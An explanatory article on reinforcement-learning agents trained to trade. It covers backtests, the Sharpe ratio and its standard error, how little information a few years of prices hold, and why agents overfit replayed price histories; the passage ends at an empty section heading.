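# Overfitting and scarce data when reinforcement-learning agents are trained to trade

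## What is a reinforcement-learning trading agent, and what is a backtest?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A reinforcement-learning trading agent observes prices in a financial market and the state of its own account, chooses what to buy or sell, and learns from the gains and losses that follow. Researchers usually train such agents on past prices and then judge them by a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done over a past period.

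Most machine learning for trading has instead used two steps. A model forecasts the next price, and a separate rule turns the forecast into a trade, such as buying when the forecast rise passes a threshold. In *Reinforcement learning in financial markets*, Fischer (2018) objected that such a model minimises forecasting error, which may not serve an investor who wants the most return for a given risk. He also objected that most of this work ignored trading costs. Reinforcement learning combines the two steps, and training can penalise the agent for trading costs from its first trade.

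*Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) reviews 167 articles from 2017 to 2025 and traces the field to work that John Moody and Matthew Saffell published in 2001. New training methods were still appearing in August 2026, including the one in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026). *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers a neighbouring subject, trading agents built on large language models. It gathers 185 studies up to the end of September 2026, 80 of which tested systems that produce actual trading decisions.

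### The trading task as a decision process

Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for repeated decisions under uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact version for an agent that trades ten cryptocurrencies.

The state is what the agent observes before it acts. Here it contains the cash in the account, the holding of each coin, the price of each coin, and six indicators per coin, which are numbers computed from recent prices and trading volume, for a total of 1 + 10 + 10 + 60 = 81 numbers. Other agents observe more of the past. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent 60 days of returns for each US stock-market sector and measures of how volatile the market has been.

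The action is the trade, expressed as a number that is positive to buy, negative to sell, and zero to hold. Sood and colleagues instead have the agent choose what fraction of the account each asset should make up, and the simulation works out the necessary trades.

The reward is the change in the account's value from one step to the next, less the cost of trading. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. During training, the policy gives a probability for each possible action, so the agent sometimes tries a trade other than the most probable one.

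Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Sood and colleagues use 0.9 with daily steps, so a reward ten trading days away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of its size.

An agent that can change its mind tomorrow still needs to look ahead, mostly because trading costs money. Ralph Neuneier of Siemens, who put portfolio management into this form in the mid-1990s, observed that the decisions are linked only when changing position has a cost. *Optimal Asset Allocation Using Adaptive Dynamic Programming*, his paper, works through an artificial exchange rate that tends to rise but becomes more likely to collapse as it gets higher. An investor already holding dollars did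 best to keep them until the rate neared the top of its range, but one still holding marks did best to stop buying dollars at a lower rate, because the remaining gain had to cover the fee. The right action therefore depends on what the investor already holds as well as on the market, so a price forecast alone isn't enough to choose it.

### One step in numbers

For example, an agent trading a single stock has $10,000 in cash and 20 shares worth $100 each, and it buys 30 more. Gort and colleagues assume a fee of 0.3% of each trade's value, which is $9 on this $3,000 purchase. By the next step, the price has risen to $102.

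| Moment | Cash | Shares | Price | Account value before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | $10,000 | 20 | $100 | $12,000 |
| After buying 30 shares | $7,000 | 50 | $100 | $12,000 |
| At the next price | $7,000 | 50 | $102 | $12,100 |

The account has gained $100, so after the $9 fee the agent receives a reward of 91. Holding would have earned 20 × $2 = 40, so the purchase added 51. If the price had fallen to $99 instead, the reward would have been −59 with the purchase and −20 for holding. The stock has to rise by 0.3% to cover the fee on the purchase, and by about 0.6% for the agent to sell the shares again without a loss.

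The equations of Gort and colleagues subtract the $9 fee from the reward but leave the cash balance at $7,000, whereas a real broker would take the fee out of the cash. The reward for this step is 91 either way. Over hundreds of trades, though, a simulation that followed those equations exactly would overstate the account's value, so it matters whether fees have been deducted from a reported final value.

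### Training on replayed prices

Learning by trial and error in a live market would be slow and would lose real money. Researchers therefore use recorded prices to build an environment, a program that stands in for the market and the broker. Sood and colleagues call this market replay.

Gort and colleagues' environment has three functions. A reset function returns to the start of the record, with the starting cash and no holdings. A step function takes the agent's trade, updates the cash and holdings, and looks up the next prices and indicators in the record. A reward function then computes the change in account value minus the fee. The agent receives the new state and the reward, then trades again until the record ends. Each run through the record is called an episode. The environment then resets, and the next episode uses the same prices.

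Replay assumes that the agent's trades do not move the price. Neuneier states explicitly that the investor is too small to influence the market. This seems fair for a modest account in heavily traded stocks, and it is convenient because the same recorded prices can be used whatever the agent does. For large orders or thinly traded assets, the assumption fails and the simulated profit is too high.

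Environments also differ in the trading costs and constraints they include. Sood and colleagues let their agent rebalance immediately and at no cost. *FinRL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source library that lets users set a fixed or percentage fee and add a bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices for buying and selling immediately. Gort and colleagues forbid a negative cash balance and carry out sales before purchases. Such choices can determine whether a strategy that trades often makes money.

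During training, the agent goes through the same price history many times. Neuneier made 1,000 passes over German stock-market data from 1986 to 1992. Sood and colleagues used five years of daily data and ran ten copies of the environment in parallel for about 600 episodes each, a total of about 7.5 million steps. Five years contain about 1,260 trading days, so the agent trained on each day roughly 6,000 times. The agent's trades and account balance change from one pass to the next, but the prices are identical every time, so the agent can memorise them.

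### The common algorithms

A training algorithm is the procedure for changing the policy in response to rewards. Fischer sorts the methods by what the agent learns. A critic-only method learns a value function, an estimate of the total future reward that each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. An actor-only method learns the policy directly. An actor-critic method learns both: the actor chooses the trade, and the critic's estimate serves as the standard for judging it. Liu and colleagues class all five of these widely used algorithms as actor-critic:

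- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update.
- **DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as the exact fraction of an account to put into each stock.
- **A2C** (advantage actor-critic) compares the result of an action with what the critic expected, and learns from several copies of the environment at once.
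- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, so that the agent goes on exploring.
- **TD3** (twin delayed DDPG) modifies DDPG with two critics, of which it uses the more cautious estimate, and with less frequent changes to the actor.

PPO uses the ratio of the probability that the new policy gives to an action to the probability that the old policy gave it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a training objective that clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. Sood and colleagues set the band at 0.75 to 1.25. If an action worked well, raising its probability to 1.25 times the old value improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Earlier deep-learning methods chose from a short list of actions. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced DDPG, which extended them to actions that can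 take any value in a range.

All of these algorithms have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or network size that the researcher fixes before training. They also use a seed, the starting number for the program's random choices. Gort and colleagues stress that performance may vary a great deal with the hyperparameters. Two agents that differ only in their seeds can also trade differently. Each configuration that someone trains or tests is a trial, whether or not it appears in the published results.

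### Backtests, data and overfitting

A backtest applies a finished strategy to past prices and records the profits and losses it would have made. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of a popular rule that needs no machine learning, which is to own a stock whenever its average price over the last few days is above its average over a longer period. Suppose the rule buys $10,000 of stock, holds it for three days with returns of +1%, −2% and +1.5%, and sells. The backtest shows a final value of 10,000 × 1.01 × 0.98 × 1.015, or about $10,046, a gain of $46. Fees of 0.3% on the purchase and on the sale total about $60, which turns the gain into a loss of about $14.

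For an agent, a backtest works like a training episode, except that the agent has stopped learning and the data should be different. Liu and colleagues divide the price record into three parts. The agent learns from the training data. Researchers use the validation data to tune the settings and choose among trained agents, and the test data for a final check on the chosen agent. In the first round of their experiment, Sood and colleagues trained five agents with different seeds on 2006–2010, kept the one that earned the highest reward in 2011, and backtested it on 2012. They then moved all the periods forward by a year and repeated the exercise, up to a final test on 2021. It is hard to keep the three parts completely separate.

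Bailey and colleagues call performance in-sample if it is measured on data used to design the strategy, and out-of-sample if it is measured on data that was not. In this example, 2011 is in-sample and only 2012 is out-of-sample. The agents never trained on data from 2011, but their results for that year were used to select the winner, so the winner's 2011 result is partly due to luck.

An agent overfits when it learns patterns that arose by chance in its training data and do not recur. Suppose a stock's three worst days in the training year all fell on a Thursday. An agent that sold every Wednesday evening and bought back on Friday would have missed all three, and its in-sample record would look excellent. But if bad days fall on weekdays at random, the three worst will share a weekday about one time in 25. The rule would then have no value the next year, and the agent would still pay trading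 fees every week.

Backtest overfitting arises one stage later, when someone picks a strategy for a good past result that came from chance. For example, the moving-average rule has 1,225 possible pairs of a shorter and a longer period between 1 and 50 days, and a computer can backtest them all in moments. One pair will have the best result even if none of them has any merit. Gort and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an agent that has learned random fluctuations in its training data. The two problems need different remedies because an agent can overfit in a single training run, whereas the selection problem grows with the number of trials.

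### The Sharpe ratio

Researchers usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which accounts for risk as well as profit. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government security pays) divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that averages 9% a year when the risk-free rate is a constant 3%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of (9 − 3) / 12 = 0.5. With the same average return but a standard deviation of 24%, the ratio would be 0.25.

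With more frequent returns the convention is to convert to a yearly figure. Bailey and colleagues give the formula as

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

where μ is the average excess return per period, σ its standard deviation, and q the number of periods in a year. An average daily excess return of 0.05% with a daily standard deviation of 1% gives 0.05 × √252, or about 0.79. The square root appears because, over a longer stretch, the average return grows in proportion to time while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. That holds if each day's return is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution, which market returns satisfy only roughly. The ratio can also mislead when a strategy earns small steady gains and now and then takes a very large loss.

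Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, calculated a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 for holding the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1970 to 1994, after subtracting the return on three-month Treasury bills. Sood and colleagues treat the risk-free rate as approximately zero, and Liu and colleagues omit it from the version they offer as a reward. In the 9% example, omitting the risk-free rate would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75, so Sharpe ratios from different papers may not be directly comparable.

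The Sharpe ratio can also serve as the agent's reward, but it describes a whole run of returns, and many training methods need a reward at every step. Moody and Saffell therefore use a differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return raises or lowers a running estimate of the ratio. Sood and colleagues train their agents on this version. In both training and testing, the ratio is estimated from a sample of past returns because the strategy's true average return and standard deviation are unknown. Bailey and colleagues warn that the estimation error is likely to be substantial.

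## How much can a few years of prices reveal?

The likely error in a backtested Sharpe ratio depends mostly on how many years the backtest covers, and far less on how many rows the dataset has. Gort and colleagues, for example, trained their agents on 87 days of five-minute cryptocurrency prices. This dataset has 25,055 rows, about as many as a century of daily stock prices, but it contains less information about average returns than one year of daily prices.

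### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived it for the Sharpe ratio under several assumptions about returns. For the simplest case, in which returns are independent of one another and all follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), Bailey and colleagues give the result as

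SE ≈ √((1 + SR²/2q) / y)

where SE is the standard error of the estimated annual ratio, SR the true annual ratio, q the number of returns per year, and y the number of years. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average return, and SR²/2q from uncertainty about the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of returns. With daily returns and a true ratio of 1, the second term is 1/504, or about 0.002. The standard error is then very close to 1/√y, which is 1 after one year, 0.5 after four and 0.32 after ten.

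These errors are large for a Sharpe ratio, which seldom exceeds 2. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the US stock market, based on ten years of returns from 2011 to 2020. That range runs from mediocre to excellent. Moody and Saffell's ratio of 0.34 for the S&P 500 is based on 25 years of returns, so its standard error is about 0.2, and even that record does not quite rule out a true ratio of zero.

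### How many years a strategy needs

The ratio divided by its standard error is roughly SR × √y. Researchers often ask for an estimate at least two standard errors above zero, which a worthless strategy reaches by luck about one time in 44. Setting SR × √y equal to 2 gives y = 4/SR², which is the formula for the first column of years below.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected estimate is two standard errors above zero | Years for an 80% chance of reaching that level |
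|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is needed because an estimate is about as likely to fall below the true ratio as above it, so after four years a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has only an even chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the true ratio must be about 2.84 standard errors above zero, which doubles the years needed. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd say that common mistakes in using the ratio include ignoring this chance of passing and the required sample size.

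A looser standard requires fewer years of data. In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) asks for 95% confidence that the true Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, so the observed ratio must be 1.645 standard errors above the threshold instead of two. With daily returns and an observed ratio of 1, it takes 2.7 years to show that the true ratio is above zero. But investors usually want more than that, since an index fund also has a positive ratio. Showing that the true ratio is above 0.5 takes almost 11 years.

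Few backtests are that long. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) gives one to ten years as the common range, and about 2.5 as a rough upper limit on the true annual ratios to expect from strategies measured on daily returns. A one-year backtest can therefore identify only an outstanding strategy, and only barely. These figures also assume that the researcher tested a single strategy, and choosing the best of many requires an even longer record.

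Uncertainty in the Sharpe ratio affects estimates of losses as well as profits. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) used simulations to estimate the maximum loss that one path in ten exceeds. Allowing for a realistic error in the Sharpe ratio raised that loss to 1.48 times the benchmark for normally distributed returns, more than any change in the shape of the returns did. Someone who treats a backtested ratio as exact is therefore likely to set aside too little money for a bad run.

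### Why more rows hardly help

If a stock starts the year at $100 and ends it at $110, its logarithmic return, the kind that adds up over time, is ln(110/100), or 9.5%. Recording the price every month splits this into twelve smaller returns, and every five minutes into thousands, but they always add up to 9.5%. So the estimate of the average yearly return depends only on the first price, the last price and the time between them.

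Volatility is different because it measures the typical size of the movements in between, so sampling prices more often gives a better estimate. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, proved both points for prices that move continuously and at random. The variance of the estimated mean is σ²/h, where σ² is the variance of returns per year and h is the number of years, so taking more observations within the same period doesn't reduce it. The variance of the estimated σ² is about 2σ⁴/n, where n is the number of observations.

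The table applies these formulas to one year of prices for a stock with a true volatility of 20%, assuming 78 five-minute intervals in a US trading day.

| Prices recorded | Returns in the year | Standard error of the average yearly return | Standard error of the volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 20 percentage points | 4.1 percentage points |
| Daily | 252 | 20 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
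| Every five minutes | 19,656 | 20 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

If the true average return is 10% a year, one year of data is too little to determine whether it is positive. Even with the 52 years of data Merton used, 20% annual volatility leaves a standard error of 2.8 percentage points in the estimated average.

In practice, sampling prices more often eventually distorts volatility estimates too. The last trade in a stock may come an hour before the market closes, so part of one day's movement shows up in the next day's figures. Merton estimated that, for this reason, daily changes in a broad index of New York stocks between 1962 and 1978 captured only about 59% of the true variance, and he corrected for it.

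The same calculation applies to an agent that moves in and out of the market. Its average return is its total profit divided by the length of the period, no matter how often the account's value is recorded. For Gort and colleagues' training data, y is 87/365, or 0.24 years, and the standard error is about 2. A strategy with no merit would have a ratio above 2 in about one such period out of six. *Dynamic Datasets and Market Environments for Financial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a more extreme case, with minute-by-minute prices for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index from 24 August to 9 September 2022. There are about 140,000 prices, but they cover only 12 trading days, so the standard error of a strategy's ratio is about 4.6. Having 30 stocks helps less than it might seem, because they tend to rise and fall together.

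### When frequent trading escapes the limit

High-frequency traders can learn within weeks whether a strategy works, which seems to contradict all this. The explanation is that they make a great many nearly independent bets, so the true ratio can be far higher. If each bet has an average profit m after costs and a standard deviation s, and the agent makes N independent bets a year, then

SR = (m/s) × √N

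Suppose a strategy's profit per bet averages 2% of its standard deviation. It then takes 10,000 bets for the expected estimate of average profit to be two standard errors above zero, however often the strategy trades. At 100 bets a year, the Sharpe ratio is 0.2 and this takes 100 years. At 10,000 bets a year, the ratio is 2 and it takes one year. At 250,000 bets a year, the ratio is 10 and it takes about two weeks.

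An agent that sees five-minute cryptocurrency prices but holds the same coins all week has observed 2,016 prices and made roughly one bet. Splitting the position into many small purchases on the same signal does not add independent bets, because the purchases will all succeed or fail together. Each bet also has to earn back its trading costs, and at the 0.3% fee that Gort and colleagues assume, few five-minute price movements are large enough to cover a purchase and a sale.

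### Why the usable sample is smaller still

The formula for the standard error assumes independent, normally distributed returns from a market that never changes. Real returns violate each assumption, mostly in ways that make a given number of years of data less informative.

Returns often depend on earlier returns. Gort and colleagues point to evidence of momentum in cryptocurrencies, where rises tend to follow rises. Suppose each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional month between returns. The variance of the average is then 1.5 times what it would be if the returns were independent, so six years of returns estimate the average only as precisely as four years of independent returns would. Dependence also distorts the conversion of a monthly Sharpe ratio to an annual one. If good and bad months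 come in runs, annual returns vary more than the usual conversion, multiplying by √12, assumes. Lo found that this error could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%.

Researchers sometimes create dependence themselves by measuring returns over overlapping periods. If they compute a 20-day return every day, consecutive returns share 19 of their 20 days, and a year of 252 returns contains only about 12 separate periods. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) warns that overlapping economic forecasts have the same problem, which makes the effective sample smaller than the nominal one.

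Fat tails, meaning extreme returns more frequent than the bell curve predicts, also widen the error, especially if the extremes are mostly losses. López de Prado gives the example of a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns. If its returns were normally distributed, the standard error would be about 0.76. The occasional large losses in its record raise the error to about 1.2 and reduce the confidence that the true ratio is above zero from 98% to 91%. The correction is much smaller for daily returns, because it depends on the Sharpe ratio per period. But no formula can correct for a loss that has not happened yet, so a strategy that earns a steady income by insuring others against a crash looks excellent in any record without one.

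Volatility also clusters, with calm days following calm days and wild days following wild ones. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derived a standard error that allows for this in a common model of volatility. *Estimation errors of the Sharpe ratio for long-memory stochastic volatility models* (2006) proves that when the clusters fade very slowly, the error shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data would no longer halve it.

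### Few crises and changing markets

A regime is a stretch of time in which the market behaves in a broadly similar way, such as a long rise or a crisis. If an agent is meant to cope with crises, the number of crises in its data matters more than the number of days. If crises arrive at random, once every eight years on average, more than half of five-year records will contain none. Sood and colleagues first trained their agents on data from 2006 to 2010, which includes a financial crisis. The agents replayed that crisis about 6,000 times, but it was still only one example, and the next crisis might start differently, spread to other assets or end sooner.

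Even half a century of prices may contain only one example of a rare event. Merton's monthly variances imply that the US stock market's annual volatility was about 46% from mid-1930 to mid-1934 and 11% from mid-1962 to mid-1966. Leaving out the four years from 1930 changed the usual estimate of the market's reward for risk (essentially its Sharpe ratio) by 33%, even though 48 years of data remained.

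Older prices add years of data, but the market may have changed since then. Statisticians call a process non-stationary if its properties, such as its average or volatility, change over time. Hoque and colleagues attribute such changes in markets to new regulation, new technology and the changing behaviour of participants. US exchanges, for instance, quoted shares in sixteenths of a dollar in the late 1990s and switched to cents in 2001. An agent trained on the older prices would learn to trade with price steps more than six times as large as today's.

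Merton recommended using as long a history as possible, but he doubted that the quantities he was estimating had stayed constant for that long. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of data, and the ratio may change during that time. A short recent record is more relevant but too noisy, while a long one gives a more precise average of conditions that may not return.

### Why games are different

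Reinforcement learning has had many of its successes in games and simulations, where data are not scarce. Researchers first tested DDPG on simulated robots, and PPO on simulated robots and video games. Both algorithms are now common in trading. A simulator can compute the result of any action, so an agent that tries something new reaches a new situation and learns from it.

A chess program that wins 51% of its games against an older version, with no draws, needs about 10,000 games for that result to stand two standard errors above 50%. This advantage is small, like the average profit per bet in the trading example, but a computer can play the games as fast as its hardware allows, and the rules of chess don't change while it plays.

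A faster computer lets a trading agent that learns from replayed prices run more episodes, but those episodes all reuse the same price history. Live trading supplies new prices, but a year of them takes a year to collect. A researcher could instead generate artificial prices from a statistical model, but would have to estimate that model from the same short history.

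## Why do these agents overfit a short price history so easily?

If a stock rises or falls by 1% each day on the toss of a fair coin, no strategy can expect a profit. But an agent that replays the same 250 days, about a trading year, often enough can memorise which days went up, hold the stock on those days and keep cash on the rest. About 125 days go up, so the agent gains about 125 percentage points in-sample (adding the daily returns without compounding). Holding the stock on the same 125 dates the next year, when the tosses are new, earns nothing on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

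Trading costs make the second year worse. The memorised policy changes position on about half of all days, so at the 0.3% fee that Gort and colleagues assume, its roughly 125 trades a year cost about 37 points. After these fees, the agent still gains about 88 points in training but loses an average of 37 points a year afterwards.

Nobody would believe a perfect record like this, because its annual Sharpe ratio before costs is about 16. Partial memorization is harder to spot. An agent that holds the stock on 60% of the up days and 40% of the down days gains 25 points before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3. That is close to the highest ratio one could reasonably expect from a real strategy, but this agent's entire gain comes from memorized noise.

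### One price path, replayed

In market replay, a different trade one day changes the agent's cash and holdings but not the next day's price. The agent can therefore explore new actions without generating any new market data.

Because the simulation assumes that trades do not move prices, the price history is enough to calculate what any trade would have earned on any day. The best policy for the training data is one that trades as if it knew future prices, and longer training can bring the agent closer to it.

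In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts reinforcement-learning researchers, whose main constraint is usually computing time, with econometricians, who worry about what they can conclude from a fixed set of data. People who train trading agents use reinforcement-learning methods, but like econometricians, they are constrained by how much a fixed set of data can tell them.

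Neural networks have more than enough adjustable weights to memorise a short price history. Gort and colleagues' agent observes 81 numbers and trades ten coins. A small network for that task, with two layers of 64 units, has about 10,000 weights, while a year contains only about 250 daily price moves per asset.

### Inputs that reveal the date

The network has to recognise the day to recall the right trade, and many common inputs make this easy. If a stock climbs from $100 to $180 during training, a price of $143 may occur in only one week. A combination of ten cryptocurrency prices almost never repeats. The account's value can also indicate the day, because every episode starts with the same cash and, once the policy settles down, the account follows nearly the same path each time.

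Price levels cause a second problem on later data. If the stock reaches $210, the network receives an input outside the range of its training data, and its response may be arbitrary.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management*, divided each stock's prices by a closing price so that one agent could handle different stocks. This removes the price level, but a sequence of 60 daily returns is still unique to the day it ends, so a large enough network can use it to look up a memorised trade.

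### Memorisation in mazes and video games

Two studies from 2018 measured memorisation in games, where researchers can generate as many new test cases as they like. For *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built grid mazes in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. They trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on unseen mazes. The highest possible score was 2.1 per maze.

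In some versions, they randomly reversed the signs of some objects' rewards in the training mazes and kept them fixed throughout training. At a reversal rate of 50%, an object's appearance doesn't predict its reward. An agent can then score well only by recognising the individual maze and recalling which objects gave positive rewards, much like the agent in the coin-flip market. The test mazes kept the normal rewards. The table gives the average score of the three best agents in each setting, all of which used a convolutional network, a type designed for images.

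| Training mazes | Normal rewards (training / test) | 40% reversed (training / test) | 50% reversed (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With 10 or 100 training mazes, the training score was perfect whether the agent had learned something useful or only noise. The 40% column is the closest to a market because it has a real pattern under heavy noise, with an object being what it seems 60% of the time. There, even an agent trained on 10,000 mazes had a test score of only 0.5. A daily trading signal that was right 60% of the time would be extraordinarily good, and no price history contains close to 10,000 separate examples of a market.

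Game researchers had often used randomness to expose memorised play, because small disturbances ruin a memorised sequence of actions. Such sequences can score well without disturbances. Brute, a program that searches for profitable sequences of actions without looking at the screen, had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried starting the agent at random places and making it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. Neither method stopped neural-network agents from memorising random rewards. Agents trained without this randomness also kept high scores when the researchers later added it to the training mazes. By analogy, starting a replay on random dates or with different amounts of cash may reveal little about overfitting if the prices stay the same.

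A larger convolutional network could memorise more but still did well on new mazes with normal rewards, so size was not decisive. A plainer network, which does not assume that an object means the same thing wherever it appears, generalised worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generalisation depends on whether the assumptions built into a network match the regularities of the task. This is discouraging for trading, which has few regularities as dependable as those of a maze.

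Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many different levels an agent must train on to generalize. Their game, CoinRun, generates levels in which a character must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. They used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and they repeated the whole experiment five times.

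After training on 100 levels, agents solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With the better of two networks, success on new levels rose to 85% after 1,000 training levels and 96% after 4,000, when the other network reached only 78%. The gap was wider in a second game with random mazes, where agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones.

A good CoinRun agent takes 50 to 500 steps to finish a level, so five years of daily prices, about 1,260 steps, are as long as roughly 3 to 25 levels. The comparison is loose, but even the smallest training set in the experiment was several times larger, and in CoinRun the reward for reaching the coin is always the same.

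The two studies differ on randomness. Cobbe and colleagues found that forcing agents to take some random actions during training improved results on new levels more than the standard remedies for overfitting did. They expect less benefit in environments that are already highly random, which would include markets.

### Settling on past winners

A policy can also overfit without memorising any dates. Liang and colleagues, who trained agents on portfolios of five Chinese stocks, report that their agent "often tends to buy only one asset at a time". In the extreme case, an agent ignores its inputs and always holds whichever asset rose most in training.

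The reward encourages overfitting. Liang and colleagues point out that without trading costs, the most profitable policy is to put everything into the asset with the highest expected return. Costs discourage switching between assets, and a reward based only on profit gives the agent little reason to diversify. Learning which asset performed best is also easier than finding a useful timing rule in noisy inputs, because the best performer is the same in every episode.

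The stock that performed best over a short price history may simply have been lucky. Suppose 30 stocks have the same true average return, and each stock's return relative to the market varies independently, with a volatility of 25% a year. Over five years, the standard error of each stock's average relative return is 25/√5, or about 11 percentage points a year. The best of 30 such results lies on average about two standard errors above the true value, so the winner will seem to have beaten the market by about 23 points a year, though none of that advantage will persist.

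The same can happen with the market as a whole. If prices mostly rose during training, holding stocks all the time earned a high reward. Liang and colleagues warn that the agent may then underestimate risk. A simple check is to feed the policy the inputs from another day and see whether its trades change.

### Overestimated values

Some algorithms estimate the value of each action and choose the highest. Q-learning, the classic example, moves its estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s towards the target

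r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The estimates contain errors, and the maximum tends to pick an action whose error is positive.

Suppose an agent can choose among five positions that are all worth zero, and its estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 1.16. With γ = 0.9, this makes the target for the previous step about 1.05 too high, and the estimate learned from that target is then used in the target for the step before it. If errors of the same size arose at every step, the estimated values would settle at more than 10 instead of zero.

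Overestimation harms the agent when noise alone makes it prefer one action over the others. Overestimating every action equally would not change its choices. In a game, the agent can try the preferred action again, get a lower reward and correct its estimate. When the agent trains on replayed prices, a stock that jumped 4% by chance on 3 March jumps 4% in every episode, so trying the action again does not correct the estimate.

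A common remedy for overestimated action values is to choose the action with one network and estimate its value with another. *Deep reinforcement trading with predictable returns* (Brini and Tantari, 2023) uses this approach, called double DQN, instead of the original deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. TD3 instead uses the lower of two critics' value estimates. These methods reduce errors that differ between the networks, but not errors that both networks learn from the same lucky returns.

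DDPG is also prone to this problem, because it trains its actor to choose the actions its critic rates highest. PPO does not maximise over estimated action values in this way. Liang and colleagues argue that trading agents don't need a value function at all. An account's value can be calculated exactly from the prices and trades, so they think estimating it only adds error.

### Seeds and settings

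Even with the same data and algorithm, two training runs can produce very different agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, using TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. They averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard test comparing the groups gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally indicate two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a striking split is easier to find than the p-value suggests. Still, someone who reads about only five runs can't tell whether they came from the better or the worse group.

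Hyperparameters can matter even more. On a simulated hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. The researchers changed nothing else, and suggest that the larger network may have needed different settings. Results also depended on the software. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network design scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running robot.

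Publication habits hid much of this variation. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some papers averaged only their best runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that most published comparisons still reported single average scores and ignored the uncertainty from having few runs. It attributes this partly to the move to benchmarks that need more computing per run.

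Later software has made individual runs easier to repeat, but results still vary between seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical agents. When the five runs used different seeds, the standard deviation of their final scores was 7% of the average. Rawat describes reinforcement learning as sensitive to hyperparameters and starting conditions, and warns that it can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

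When prices are noisy, many different policies can earn similar rewards in training, and the random seed partly determines which one the agent learns. Averaging over more seeds gives a better estimate of how the algorithm performs on that price history, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance patterns in the history itself. In the coin-flip market, a hundred agents with different seeds could all memorise the same 125 days and agree perfectly, yet their policies would be useless the next year.

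### Flaws in the simulated market

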